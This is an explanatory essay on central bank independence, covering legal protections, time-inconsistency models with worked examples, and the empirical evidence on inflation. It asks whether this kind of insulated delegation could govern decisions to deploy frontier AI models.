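# Central bank independence as a model for delegating decisions to deploy AI

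## What is central bank independence, and what is a decision to deploy AI?

Central bank independence is the legal and practical protection of a central bank's interest rate decisions from instruction by elected politicians. Many democracies wrote it into law from the 1990s onwards, and van 't Klooster (2025), in *Central Banks*, reports that at least 78 national constitutions mention the status of the central bank. The arrangement is odd for a democracy because central bankers' decisions affect the mortgage payments of millions of households, yet they never stand for election. Its defenders argue that elected governments find it hard to keep a promise of low inflation, a difficulty that economists call time inconsistency. Central bank independence is a form of insulated delegation, which means giving a public power to officials whom elected politicians can neither instruct nor dismiss at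 will. Whether insulated delegation could suit decisions about advanced AI depends first on what central bankers were given and what a decision to deploy an AI model involves.

### Setting an interest rate

Commercial banks keep accounts at the central bank, which pays interest on the money in them. In the United Kingdom, the rate it pays is called Bank Rate. A commercial bank that earns 4% by leaving its money there has little reason to lend to a customer for less, so when Bank Rate rises, the rates on loans and savings usually rise too. The Bank of England's *Interest rates and Bank Rate* (2026) explains that more expensive loans leave households with less to spend on other things, saving pays better, and firms with fewer customers are slower to raise their prices. On a £200,000 loan that tracks Bank Rate, a rise of a quarter of a percentage point costs the borrower about £500 a year.

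The Bank's Monetary Policy Committee raised the rate by that amount on 5 November 2026, from 3.75% to 4%. Inflation stood at 3.5%, and the Bank expected it to reach about 5% by mid-2027 as conflict in the Middle East pushed up energy costs. The Bank had so far seen little sign of those costs spreading into other prices and wages, but it raised the rate because it forecast that they would. Borrowers began to pay more at once for a future benefit that nobody could yet observe.

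A nine-member committee votes on the Bank of England's interest rate eight times a year. According to the Bank's *Inflation and interest rates FAQs*, five members are Bank officials and four are outsiders appointed by the Chancellor of the Exchequer, the British finance minister. Staff present the latest data, the members debate it in two meetings, and at a third they vote on the rate that the Governor thinks most of them will support. Members who disagree say what they would have done instead. The Bank publishes the decision and the minutes the next day and keeps a record of how each member voted. According to the Bank's account of the 1998 law that set up the committee, a Treasury official may attend and speak but not vote.

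### The legal devices

Fixed terms are the most familiar protection. The six members of the European Central Bank's executive board serve eight years and cannot be reappointed, so they have no reason to seek favour with whoever makes the appointments. Terms are shorter elsewhere. The OECD's *Central banks' governance and operations*, which compares twelve central banks, lists seven years for Australia's governor and four for the head of the US Federal Reserve. The *Bank of England Act 1998* gives the four outside members of Britain's monetary policy committee three-year terms, so a chancellor can fill all four seats within one parliament.

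A fixed term gives a governor little protection if a minister can cut it short. *Schedule 1 Court of Directors* (1998), part of the same Act, allows the Bank to remove its Governor only with the Chancellor's consent and only for more than three months' absence from meetings of its governing court, bankruptcy, or being "unable or unfit" to do the job. Limiting removal to stated grounds like these is called for-cause removal protection. Raising rates before an election is not among the grounds, although "unfit" leaves some room for argument. This protection varies more between countries than general descriptions of central banking suggest. In five of the OECD's twelve cases (Australia, Brazil, India, Switzerland and Turkey), the executive can dismiss the governor without any other body's agreement. The OECD lists the United States as "unclear", a doubt that stems from wider disputes in American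 law about the president's power of removal.

A government that cannot give a central bank orders can still control it by withholding money. The 1998 Act therefore set out the Bank of England's funding in law. It also removed monetary policy from the matters on which the Treasury could give the Bank directions, according to a Bank of England note on its charter. Sweden's constitution goes further and forbids any public authority to determine how the central bank decides on monetary policy. Such explicit bans on instruction are rare among the OECD's twelve, but most of them have a law that stops the central bank from financing government spending or buying debt directly from the government. Without such a law, a finance ministry could leave the interest rate alone and have the bank pay the government's bills with new money.

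Under *Part II Monetary Policy* (1998), the British Treasury may give the Bank of England directions on monetary policy after consulting the Governor, if it is satisfied that the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require them. It must lay the order containing them before Parliament, and both Houses must approve it within 28 days. Such a rule is an override, which lets elected politicians set aside a delegated decision, but only openly and by a stated procedure. The rest of the law tries to prevent private pressure, such as a telephone call to the Governor. The OECD treats legal independence as necessary but insufficient, because politicians in countries with weak institutions find ways to pressure a central bank whatever its statute says.

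### Who chooses the goal

These devices don't determine what the central bank should aim at. Economists distinguish goal independence, the freedom to choose the objective, from instrument independence, the freedom to choose how to reach an objective that others set. Nearly every modern central bank has instrument independence. A legislature or treaty sets the goal in the bank's mandate, in broad or narrow terms, so banks differ in how much say they have over it.

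| Central bank | Broad goal | Who turns it into a number |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | Price stability; subject to that, support for the government's economic policy (Act of Parliament) | The Treasury |
| Federal Reserve | Maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates (Act of Congress) | The Federal Reserve |
| European Central Bank | Price stability; without prejudice to that, support for general economic policies in the EU (EU treaty) | The European Central Bank |

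All three targets are 2% inflation, but they differ in who could change them. In Britain, a minister could do it by letter. The *Bank of England Act 1998* requires the Treasury to define price stability at least once a year, and Chancellor John Healey re-confirmed the 2% target in October 2026, according to ABC Money's *Healey keeps Bank of England's 2% inflation target* (2026). If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target, as it was in November at 3.5%, the Governor must write the Chancellor an open letter explaining why.

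The Federal Reserve has more freedom. Congress gave it several aims and, as van 't Klooster points out, no guidance on what to do when they conflict, so the bank chose its own inflation target and decides how much unemployment to accept in pursuit of it. The European Central Bank has a clearer order of priorities, with price stability first. It also chose its own inflation target, and its mandate is harder for politicians to revise because changing the treaty requires every member state to agree.

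Some arrangements fall in between. The Bank of Canada sets rates alone but agrees its inflation target with the federal government every five years. The two renewed the 2% target on 5 November 2026 (Lord, 2026, *Bank of Canada keeps 2% inflation target in mandate renewal*). Van 't Klooster finds that, among the major central banks, only the Bank of England receives its numerical target from the finance ministry.

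Even there, ends and means are not fully separate. *Remit for the Monetary Policy Committee*, which Reeves (2024) sent the Bank when she was chancellor, allows the committee to let inflation miss the target for a time if forcing it back would make output swing too much. The committee chooses how quickly to bring inflation back, and doing it faster can mean more lost jobs. The remit requires the committee to say how long it intends to take and what trade-offs it made.

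### What deploying a model involves

A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Training one produces its weights, a very large file of numbers, and deployment means putting the model to use. This often starts inside the developer, where engineers run the model to write code or carry out research, including research on its successor, and outsiders may know nothing about it. The developer often then gives access to a few chosen customers or testers. In a public release, the developer may keep the weights on its own machines and let anyone use the model through an app or a paid connection, or it may publish the weights for anyone to download.

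The two kinds of public release differ most when something goes wrong. A developer that keeps the weights can withdraw the model by switching off access, though it cannot undo what users have already done with it. Once the weights are published, the developer cannot withdraw them, because other people have copies. Interest rate decisions have no equivalent to publishing weights. If the November rise was a mistake, the committee could reverse it about six weeks later. Borrowers would have lost some money, but the Bank would still control the rate.

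A deployment decision also has more parts than a decision on Bank Rate. Someone has to decide who gets access, for which uses, and with which safeguards, such as refusing dangerous requests or checking customers' identity. Much of this depends on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, that require extra safeguards or a halt. A threshold might be the ability to give a novice real help in making a biological weapon, or to break into well-defended computer networks without human guidance.

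### Four classes of decision

"Should this model be deployed?" can therefore be several questions, and an institution that answers one well may be a poor choice for another. It helps to sort the decisions into four classes.

1. Routine release: tests place the model below every capability threshold, and the developer wants to offer it to customers or the public.
2. Release above a threshold with safeguards: the model has a dangerous ability, and someone must judge whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough.
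3. First deployment of a system expected to be transformative: transformative AI is AI whose effects on society would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution, and this is the decision to put such a system to use for the first time, inside the developer or outside it.
4. Emergency halt or recall: a model is already in use, or about to be, and someone must decide quickly whether to stop it.

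A laboratory can at least try to measure whether a model crosses a capability threshold before releasing it. But transformative AI is defined by effects on society comparable to an industrial revolution, which can't be observed in a test environment. Placing a system in class 3 therefore always depends on a forecast, and forecasters may disagree widely. A system could also pass every safety test and still belong in class 3. Even if it never helped anyone build a weapon and did exactly what its users asked, it might put a large part of the workforce out of a job, or give one company or state a decisive advantage over the others.

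Models can also change class. Users may discover abilities in a routine release that its developer's tests missed, or combine the model with new tools that take it past a threshold. If a system's largest effect comes from internal use, by speeding up its developer's own research, the class 3 decision may come months before any product launch, and an authority that examined only public releases would review it too late. Whoever decides a model's class already has much of the power over its deployment.

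### Who decides in late 2026

Developers make most decisions to deploy AI. They write their own safety frameworks, in which they set thresholds and promise safeguards, and then judge whether their own models comply. Governments intervene case by case. In June 2026 the Trump administration in effect restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that campaigns for binding federal rules, describes this as a de facto licensing scheme. It notes that California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, but that no current law requires a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately. It also claims that each of the three leading developers has retreated from its own safety commitments or worked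 around them in the past two years. ARI is an advocate in this debate, and the piece does not describe the cases behind that claim.

In central banking terms, a developer that writes its own framework has both goal and instrument independence, but it has no public mandate and has a commercial interest in the result. The June interventions were closer to the opposite, with politicians deciding each case as it came up, and neither arrangement is insulated delegation. ARI wants government to have the final authority to set and enforce standards, a defined procedure for pausing or prohibiting a deployment, and penalties that "cannot be subject to political whims". That last demand partly resembles the case for an independent central bank, though a rule that binds ministers could meet it without a new body of protected officials.

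Most of the power to deploy AI is private, so a legislature would have to create a public power to permit or forbid deployment before it could delegate that power. Central bank reformers did not have to take this step in Britain, where the Treasury already had power over monetary policy in 1998 and Parliament moved it to the Bank of England. A legislature regulating AI would then have to decide how much discretion to delegate. It might set the thresholds itself and let an insulated body judge whether a given model meets them, which is roughly the British arrangement for inflation. Or it might require only "acceptable risk" and let the body decide what that means, which is closer to the American arrangement. Which of the four classes, if any, could elected politicians delegate in either of these ways?

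## Why would an elected government give up control of interest rates?

The main argument in economics for handing interest rates to a central bank is that a government that keeps control of them struggles to make people believe its promise of low inflation. This disbelief leaves the country with higher inflation and no benefit in return. If the government gives the decision to someone whose promise people do believe, it can end up closer to what it wanted. Expertise is a less convincing reason to delegate, because a finance ministry can hire economists too.

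*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) sets out the general problem. One of its examples is a flood plain where it would be best for everyone if nobody built houses. The government announces that it will never pay for flood defences there. But once houses stand on the plain, building dams and levees is better than letting them flood, so the government will build them. People foresee this, so they buy plots. Refusing to pay was the best plan when the government announced it, but not once the houses existed. This is the time inconsistency that defenders of central bank independence have in mind.

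Patents pose the same problem. Once an invention exists, society gains most if anyone may copy it, but people would invent less if they expected the government to cancel their patents. Kydland and Prescott also suspected that oil companies in the 1970s were holding back investment because they expected price controls later. In each case officials have good reasons to break their word, and the damage comes from people expecting them to do so.

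Milton Friedman had already argued that monetary policy should follow fixed rules because officials know too little about how strongly and how quickly their decisions affect the economy. Kydland and Prescott's argument applies even to officials who understand the economy perfectly and share the public's aims.

### How a promise of low inflation fails

Workers and firms often agree wages a year or more ahead, and they base them on the inflation they expect. If inflation turns out higher, firms sell at higher prices while wages stay where they were. Labour has become cheaper in real terms, so firms hire more people and produce more. If everyone saw the inflation coming, wages already allow for it and output doesn't change. In symbols:

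y = y* + a(π − πᵉ)

Here y is output, y* is its natural level (the level it reaches when inflation is as expected), π is inflation, πᵉ is expected inflation, and a measures how strongly output responds to a surprise. The government and the public dislike inflation, and they would also like more output than y*. Their loss, which they want as small as possible, is:

L = ½π² + ½λ(y − y* − k)²

k is the extra output that politicians want, and λ is the weight they put on output relative to inflation. Zero inflation is the ideal here only for simplicity. With a 2% target, π would be inflation's distance from 2%.

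Barro and Gordon (1981) argued in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model* that income taxes and unemployment benefits can keep employment below the level that would be best for society. A government acting purely in the public interest would then want output above its natural level, so k would be above zero.

The order of events matters. The government promises zero inflation, workers and firms form their expectations and fix wages, and only then does the government choose actual inflation. By that point πᵉ is a fact that it can no longer change. Its best choice satisfies:

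π + λa[a(π − πᵉ) − k] = 0

The first term is the cost of a little more inflation, and the rest is the value of the output that it would bring. But workers and firms understand the government's position and can work out its choice in advance. Expected inflation therefore equals actual inflation, the surprise disappears, and what remains is:

π = λak

Suppose that a = 1, λ = 0.5 and k = 4, with output and inflation in per cent.

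| Situation | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Output relative to y* | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People believe the promise and the government keeps it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| People believe the promise and the government breaks it | 0 | 1.33 | +1.33 | 2.67 |
| People foresee that the government will break it | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| People expect 2% but the government delivers zero | 2 | 0 | −2 | 9 |

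If the government keeps its promise, the loss is 4, because output stays 4% below what everyone would like. Surprise inflation of 1.33% cuts the loss to 2.67, so a government whose promise people believe has a reason to break it. If people then came to expect 1.33%, the government would choose 1.78%, and if they expected 1.78%, it would choose 1.93%. Inflation settles at 2%, where the harm from a little more inflation would equal the benefit of the extra output. Output is then back at y*, and the loss is 6 instead of 4.

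An honest minister can't solve the problem just by delivering zero inflation. If wages already assume 2% inflation, zero inflation makes labour more expensive, output falls by 2%, and the loss is 9. The public has to believe the promise of zero inflation before it fixes wages. The government lacks a credible commitment, a promise that others believe because breaking it would be hard or would harm whoever made it.

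Besides the prospect of more jobs, governments are tempted by inflation because it shrinks the real value of their existing debt. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, put American public debt at about $1 trillion in 1981, so each extra percentage point of surprise inflation was worth about $10 billion to the government. Lenders know this and demand higher interest from a government they don't trust, which gives even a cynical finance minister a reason to want someone else in charge of inflation.

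### Elections are a separate problem

A more familiar argument for central bank independence is that politicians cut interest rates before elections. Jobs and spending pick up in time for the vote, and inflation arrives after it. Economists call this the electoral business cycle, and William Nordhaus published an influential formal model of it in 1975. The argument depends on voters having short memories and politicians caring little about what happens after the election.

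Time inconsistency requires neither short-sighted policymakers nor conflicting interests. Kydland and Prescott wrote that the poor result is "not due to myopia", since their policymaker considers how each decision affects the entire future. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, pointed out that this was surprising because people have always complained about greedy rulers and conflicting interests, but here the problem arises in a society of identical households. The example above has no election and no conflict between government and public, and the loss is still 6.

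The two problems should also raise inflation at different times. Short-sighted politicians would push it up around elections, while time inconsistency would keep it too high throughout a parliament. A more patient finance minister might solve the first problem without solving the second.

A central banker with a long, secure term might do the same. If the new governor had the same λ and k as the minister, and faced a public that judged each year separately, inflation would still be 2%. In this simple model, protecting an official from elections is therefore not enough. The official also needs different aims or incentives from the minister's.

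### Appointing someone who disagrees with the public

Rogoff (1985) showed in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* that society can do better by appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation, relative to employment, than society does. Economists call this person a "conservative" central banker, but the term doesn't refer to party politics.

Suppose the governor's λ is 0.1 instead of 0.5. The public knows this and expects inflation of 0.1 × 1 × 4, or 0.4%, and the governor delivers it. Society still judges the result by its own λ of 0.5, so its loss is 4.08. That is far below the loss of 6 under the minister, and close to the loss of 4 when the promise is kept.

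This arrangement has a drawback when a shock hits the economy after people have fixed wages. Suppose a jump in energy costs would cut output by 3%. A decision-maker with society's λ would let inflation rise by one percentage point to limit the fall in output to 2%. The conservative governor lets inflation rise by only 0.27 points, so output falls by 2.73% and more people lose their jobs than society would have chosen.

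How much this matters depends on how often such shocks come and how large they are. The last column below adds random shocks to output, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of two percentage points.

| Who decides | Average inflation | Loss without shocks | Average loss with shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government free to choose, λ = 0.5 | 2 | 6 | 6.67 |
| Conservative central banker, λ = 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.08 | 4.92 |
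| Central banker who cares only about inflation, λ = 0 | 0 | 4 | 5.00 |
| Government bound by the best possible rule | 0 | 4 | 4.67 |

Without shocks, the ideal governor would care only about inflation. With shocks, that governor does slightly worse than one who also cares somewhat about output, so Rogoff concluded that the weight on inflation should be large but finite. In this example, the conservative governor still beats the government unless the standard deviation of the shocks exceeds 6.6 percentage points, which would mean a very unstable economy. But the margin depends on k. If politicians wanted only a little extra output, the inflation problem would be small, and the harm from the governor's poorer response to shocks could easily outweigh the benefit of lower inflation.

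Debelle and Fischer raised a related doubt about the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, which economists often held up as the model of a conservative central bank. It kept prices stable in the early 1980s and in 1993–94, but Germany lost a lot of output. They found it puzzling that a bank with so much credibility had presided over two big recessions. If people believed a central bank, expected inflation would fall along with actual inflation, and output wouldn't have to drop. The recessions may have resulted from the weak response to bad shocks that Rogoff described, or the Bundesbank may have had less credibility than its admirers thought.

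### Other ways to change the incentives

The clumsy response to shocks comes from changing the governor's λ, so several economists looked for a remedy that left λ alone. In 1995 Carl Walsh proposed giving the central banker a performance contract with a financial penalty for inflation. In the worked example, a penalty worth 2 units of loss for each percentage point of inflation exactly cancels the temptation to inflate. Average inflation falls to zero and the governor still responds to shocks as society would wish, so the average loss is 4.67, the same as under the best possible rule. Obstfeld pointed out in the lecture notes *Issues in Monetary Policy* that politicians must commit to paying exactly what the contract states, but the original problem was that people don't believe politicians' commitments. A minister enjoying a boom might be reluctant to fine the governor who produced it.

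An inflation target can have the same effect as Walsh's penalty without any payment. Svensson's *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* sets the central bank's target below the inflation rate that society wants, by exactly the expected overshoot. In the example, a bank that aims for −2% inflation delivers zero. The algebra is the same as for Walsh's penalty, and the result is better than with Rogoff's conservative banker, provided that this year's unemployment doesn't carry over into the next. The arrangement also requires the public to trust a bank that misses its target every year.

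McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, questioned whether a central bank needs such devices, since nothing forces it to give in to the temptation. It could respond to recessions and booms without trying to hold output above its natural level. In the formula, this means setting k to zero. Average inflation is then zero whatever the value of λ, and the bank still responds correctly to shocks.

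The point is persuasive, because a central banker who understands the model knows that the inflation produces no extra output on average. A minister may know this too, but voters will keep asking the minister for more jobs, and the effects of taxes and benefits give them reason to. A mandate that puts price stability first, as the British and European ones do, lets the central banker ignore that request. It works by narrowing the official's goals and doesn't require an official with unusual preferences.

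Susanne Lohmann's 1992 proposal dealt with the opposite danger, that a conservative governor would keep inflation too low in a catastrophe. She kept Rogoff's banker but let the government override the banker's decision if it accepted a penalty. In the example, if people expect 0.4% inflation, the government could reduce the loss by taking over after wages are fixed. The reduction would be 0.85 in a calm year and 4.77 if a shock were about to cut output by 6%. If overriding added 3 to the government's own loss, the government would leave the governor alone in calm years but have reason to step in during the catastrophe. A governor who would rather compromise than be overridden would then allow just enough inflation to prevent it, so the threat can work without being used. The British override is similar, with the parliamentary vote as part of the penalty.

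The penalty for overriding the central bank has to be moderate. If it were close to zero, the government would override the bank every year and the public would expect 2% inflation again. If it were so severe that the government never overrode the bank, Lohmann's arrangement would be no different from Rogoff's.

### Could a government rely on its reputation?

Governments set interest rates many times, and one that breaks a promise of low inflation this year will still want people to believe it next year. In their 1983 paper, Barro and Gordon asked whether this need to be believed could replace a formal commitment. They assumed that after a broken promise the public expects high inflation for one period and then trusts the government again.

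In the worked example, breaking the promise reduces this year's loss by 1.33, from 4 to 2.67, but raises next year's by 2, from 4 to 6, because people then expect 2% inflation. A government that gives next year's loss more than two-thirds of the weight of this year's would therefore keep inflation at zero even without an independent central bank.

Barro and Gordon's own version was less favourable because they assumed that each extra point of surprise inflation brings the same benefit as the one before. The temptation to cheat at zero inflation then always exceeds the punishment. The lowest credible inflation rate is the rate under discretion multiplied by (1 − q)/(1 + q), where q is the weight the government puts on the next period. If the rate under discretion is 2%, a government with a q of 0.9 can sustain about 0.1%, while one with a q of 0.5 can sustain only 0.67%.

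Elections matter again here, because a minister with an even chance of losing office within the year may give next year's loss only half weight. That is too little to sustain zero inflation in either version. A European Central Bank board member with an eight-year term can look further ahead. Long terms may therefore help with time inconsistency after all, because they give the official more time to suffer from a bad reputation.

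Reputation alone is unreliable, however. The theory doesn't determine how long the public will withhold its trust. Different answers allow many outcomes, and Barro and Gordon admitted that they had no satisfactory way to choose between them. Obstfeld notes that some of these outcomes have low inflation and some are hardly better than having no reputation to lose. People also can't always tell cheating from bad luck. An oil shock and a reckless minister can both produce 5% inflation, so the public may punish an honest government or forgive a dishonest one. A published mandate makes that judgement easier by giving the public a standard to measure the decision-maker against.

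### Can the government take the power back?

McCallum's second objection applies to almost everything above. A government that can't be trusted to keep inflation low can't be trusted to leave the central bank alone either. McCallum writes that contracts between governments and central banks do not overcome the problem but "merely relocate it", because the government can still break the contract it signed. It can also repeal a law it passed.

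In the worked example, with the conservative governor in charge and wages fixed, the government could reduce the loss by 0.85 by seizing control. If it could do this overnight, workers would expect it to and would ask for wages that allowed for 2% inflation from the start. The governor's dislike of inflation would then make no difference.

The best reply is that changing a law takes time and happens in public. Suppose most wage agreements last a year and repealing the central bank's independence takes longer. Workers see the bill going through parliament and allow for higher inflation in their next agreement. By the time the government controls interest rates, people expect 2% inflation, and the government is worse off than before, with a loss of 6 instead of 4.08.

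Kydland and Prescott suggested a delay of this sort in 1977, though for rules rather than for an independent central bank. Congress would legislate the rules for monetary and fiscal policy, and any new rule would take effect only after two years. More recently, Clayton and Schaab (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Inflation Targets*, studied a central bank that knows more about the economy than firms do. In their model, the bank can safely be allowed to change its own inflation target as long as it does so one period in advance, because people then learn of the change before they make their plans.

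The time it takes to change the law gives more protection to people with wage agreements, which may expire before the change, than to holders of thirty-year government bonds. A government that needed two years to regain control of interest rates could still use inflation to shrink debts it had taken on long before. Long-term lenders therefore have to rely on repeal being politically damaging.

A government can also influence a central bank without repealing any law, by appointing friendlier people when terms run out or pressuring a governor in private. Obstfeld asks his students to picture Alan Greenspan, then head of the Federal Reserve, sitting with Hillary Clinton at her husband's State of the Union address, and to consider why Greenspan later endorsed George W. Bush's tax cuts. This doesn't prove anything about interest rates, but informal influence requires neither a long delay nor a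 public vote. The British override is also quick. Its 28-day limit is far shorter than most wage agreements last, so its protection comes almost entirely from publicity.

McCallum is right that a government can't create trust by signing a contract with its own central bank. But a promise to leave a law alone is easier to keep than a promise about inflation. A government that controls interest rates is tempted at every decision to set them slightly too low, and it can do so quietly by citing the state of the economy. To repeal a central bank law, it has to win a majority, debate the change in public and explain it to lenders. How well delegation works depends on how strong these obstacles are, which varies from country to country.

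### What makes delegation work here

Inflation suits delegation for several reasons, the most basic being that people act on what they expect the government to do later. Kydland and Prescott showed that if expected future policy had no effect on present decisions, the best plan would remain best over time, so the government would have no reason to bind itself to it. An official who couldn't be dismissed might still be more expert or less partisan than a minister, but those are separate arguments for delegation, and they don't explain why a capable, public-spirited government would want to give up a power.

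Delegation also creates no losing side on average. In the model, output settles at its natural level whoever sets interest rates, so the minister's 2% inflation brings no benefit. The government therefore has no long-run choice between jobs and stable prices to hand over. The central banker does have to choose, after each shock, how much unemployment to accept in order to hold inflation down. The case for delegation is strongest where those choices matter little compared with the needless inflation it avoids. If a decision permanently settled which groups gained and which lost, delegating it to someone with unusual preferences would let that person choose between those groups.

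The public must also be able to notice a broken promise. Kydland and Prescott wanted rules that were simple and easy to understand, so that any departure would be obvious. Statistical offices publish inflation every month, and anyone can compare it with a target of 2%. Oil prices and other shocks make this comparison less reliable in a single year, but they matter much less over ten years. Without such a measure, people couldn't tell whether the central banker was keeping the promise or the government had quietly taken over.

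Finally, interest rates have to be set repeatedly. A central bank can correct a mistake at a later meeting, and a government that seizes control has to live with higher expected inflation for years afterwards. That prospect is much of the reason governments don't seize control. A government that needed to use a power only once would have less to fear, because it could take the power back, use it, and would not need the public's trust afterwards.

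## Has central bank independence delivered low inflation?

Since the 1950s, rich countries with more independent central banks have usually had lower inflation, but economists still disagree about how much of the difference independence caused. The theory of time inconsistency predicts that independence will stabilize prices without reducing average output. To test either claim, researchers first had to find a way to measure independence.

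### Scoring the law

Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, scored the central bank laws of 72 countries, 21 industrial and 51 developing, in four periods between 1950 and 1989. They rated each law on 16 criteria, each scored from 0 (least independent) to 1 (most independent). A governor's term of more than eight years earned 1, and a term of under four years earned 0. A law that allowed dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy earned 0.83, and one that let the executive dismiss the governor unconditionally earned 0. Limits on lending to the government made up 50% of the final score, the rules on the governor 20%, and control over policy and the bank's objectives 15% each.

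The index gave a bank more points if its law made price stability its only goal than if the law also mentioned employment. It therefore partly measures how "conservative", in Rogoff's sense, the legislature wanted the bank to be, as well as the bank's freedom from politicians.

Industrial countries with higher legal independence scores had lower inflation. The estimate implies that moving from Britain's score in the 1980s (0.27) to West Germany's (0.69) would cut inflation by about two and a half percentage points a year. In developing countries, the score had no detectable relation to inflation, although their laws were on the whole as protective as those of industrial countries.

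In the industrial countries, limits on lending to the government accounted for the link between central bank independence and low inflation. The governor's term and protection from dismissal, the bank's control over policy, and its stated objectives made no significant contribution. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* treats a similar result as irrelevant to the US Congress, since the Federal Reserve already cannot finance the government directly. The evidence is therefore stronger for banning central bank lending to the government than for protecting officials from dismissal by a minister.

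Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, averaged two earlier indices of independence for 16 rich countries and compared the result with each country's inflation and output. Between 1955 and 1988 the correlation between independence and inflation was almost perfectly negative, according to *Central bank independence and inflation* (2023), a policy note from the European research network SUERF. Alesina and Summers found little sign that independence affected growth, unemployment or real interest rates, which fits the model in which output settles at its natural level whoever is in charge. But 16 countries are too few to separate the effect of independence from the effects of everything else that distinguished West Germany and Switzerland from Italy and Spain.

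### When practice departs from the law

A government can get rid of a central bank governor before the legal term ends. In Argentina, governors by custom offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed, so they lasted about a year on average between 1950 and 1989. Cukierman and colleagues therefore also counted how often each country replaced its governor, and found that the legal term was a poor guide to how long governors actually served.

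The table gives their figures for six countries in the 1980s, with inflation converted from the logarithms in which they reported it.

| Country | Legal score | Changes of governor per year | Average inflation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 0.69 | 0.10 | 3 |
| United States | 0.48 | 0.10 | 5 |
| Turkey | 0.46 | 0.40 | about 50 |
| Argentina | 0.40 | 1.00 | about 320 |
| United Kingdom | 0.27 | 0.10 | 7 |
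| Japan | 0.18 | 0.30 | 3 |

By law, Turkey's central bank was almost as independent as the American one and much more so than the British, but Turkey replaced its governor every two and a half years. Among developing countries, faster turnover went with clearly higher inflation. The estimated relationship implies that a country with 10% inflation would see it rise to about 17% if it replaced its governor every two and a half years instead of every five. Japan had one of the least independent central banks in the industrial world but some of the lowest inflation. Cukierman and colleagues attribute the low inflation to a finance ministry that was unusually hostile to inflation.

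Turnover of central bank governors has weaknesses as a measure of independence. A governor who does whatever the minister wants may keep the job for decades, so low turnover can mean either independence or obedience. Governments also dismiss governors because inflation is high. Cukierman and colleagues found that high turnover in one decade predicted higher inflation in the next, and that high inflation also predicted more turnover. They described this as a vicious circle, in which inflation discredits the bank and the weakened bank then allows more inflation.

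### Independence, or the people who wanted it?

McCallum objected that a government able to grant independence can also take it back. Posen (1995), in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, argued that banks would stop it from doing so. As lenders, they lose from unexpected inflation. They are also well organised, and central bankers and ministers rely on them for information. Posen argued that a strong financial lobby leads a country both to protect its central bank and to tolerate the pain of reducing inflation. If he is right, independence and low inflation are correlated largely because the same lobby produces both.

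To test this, Posen scored 17 rich countries between 1950 and 1989 on four features that should make such a lobby united and effective. These were whether banks could combine lending with securities or insurance business, whether a body other than the central bank supervised them, whether the country was a federation, and whether few parties sat in its legislature. Countries with higher scores had more independent central banks and lower inflation. An increase of one standard deviation in the score was associated with inflation 1.3 percentage points lower. Once Posen controlled for the score, legal independence no longer predicted inflation. He found a similar but weaker pattern when he added 15 developing countries.

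Posen's index doesn't measure lobbying or bankers' opinions. Four of the five industrial countries with the highest scores for legal independence in the 1980s (West Germany, Switzerland, Austria and the United States) were federations, and federalism could matter for reasons unrelated to banks. Belgium also fits poorly with the idea that support for stable prices reliably produces independence. In the 1980s it had the highest score on Posen's index but, according to Cukierman and colleagues, the least independent central bank of any industrial country. Its inflation was 5%, below the typical 7%, which suggests that such support can help keep inflation low without legal independence.

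Campillo and Miron (1996), in *Why Does Inflation Differ Across Countries?*, tested a longer list of possible causes and concluded that central bank independence mattered relatively little, while openness to trade and the government's need for revenue mattered more. Openness may matter because surprise inflation weakens the currency, which hurts more in a country that imports much of what it buys. The need for revenue may matter because a government that struggles to collect ordinary taxes has more reason to raise money through inflation. Neither finding contradicts the theory of time inconsistency. A government in an open economy may be less tempted to inflate, and so have less need of an independent central bank.

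In *Inflation and Central Bank Independence*, Klomp and de Haan (2010) combined 59 studies and found significant publication bias, meaning that journals were more likely to print results that showed an effect. After allowing for that bias, they still found that independence affected inflation. In *Central Bank Independence and Inflation in Transition Economies*, Iwasaki and Uegaki (2015) pooled 282 estimates and also found lower inflation where banks were more independent, both in the former communist countries and elsewhere. Combining studies makes chance a less likely explanation, but it can't remove an error that most of them share, as would happen if most of the 59 studies left out the strength of the financial lobby.

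Results also depend on the countries and period studied. Cukierman and colleagues found that legal independence affected inflation only in rich countries. A later study of 51 countries, *Central bank independence and inflation—Old story told anew*, found the effect mainly in less advanced ones. One possible reason is that by then most rich countries had both independent central banks and low inflation, so few differences remained to explain. The SUERF note concludes that economists have had trouble finding a significant effect across all groups of countries and all periods.

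Better data on when laws changed has helped researchers work out the direction of cause and effect. Romelli, in *The political economy of reforms in Central Bank design*, tracked legal reforms in 154 countries between 1972 and 2017 and found that they tended to follow high inflation. Comparing countries at one moment may therefore understate the benefit of independence, because the countries that have just reformed are often those with high inflation. Comparing the same country before and after reform may overstate the benefit, because inflation often falls from a peak even without reform.

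### Nixon and Burns

One way around these problems is to study changes in political pressure while the law stays the same. Drechsel (2026), in *Political Pressure on the Fed*, went through the daily schedules of American presidents from 1933 to 2016 and found more than 800 meetings and calls with Federal Reserve officials. Richard Nixon had 160 and Bill Clinton had 6, although the Fed was legally independent under both.

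A president may meet the Fed's chair to get advice in a recession rather than to apply pressure, so Drechsel built the analysis on an episode with a known political motive. Nixon believed that tight money had contributed to his defeat in the 1960 election, and he wanted an easier policy before the November 1972 election. He met Arthur Burns, the Fed's chair and an old friend, 17 times in each of the last two quarters of 1971. Burns recorded the demands in a private diary and wrote that the president "will do anything to be reelected".

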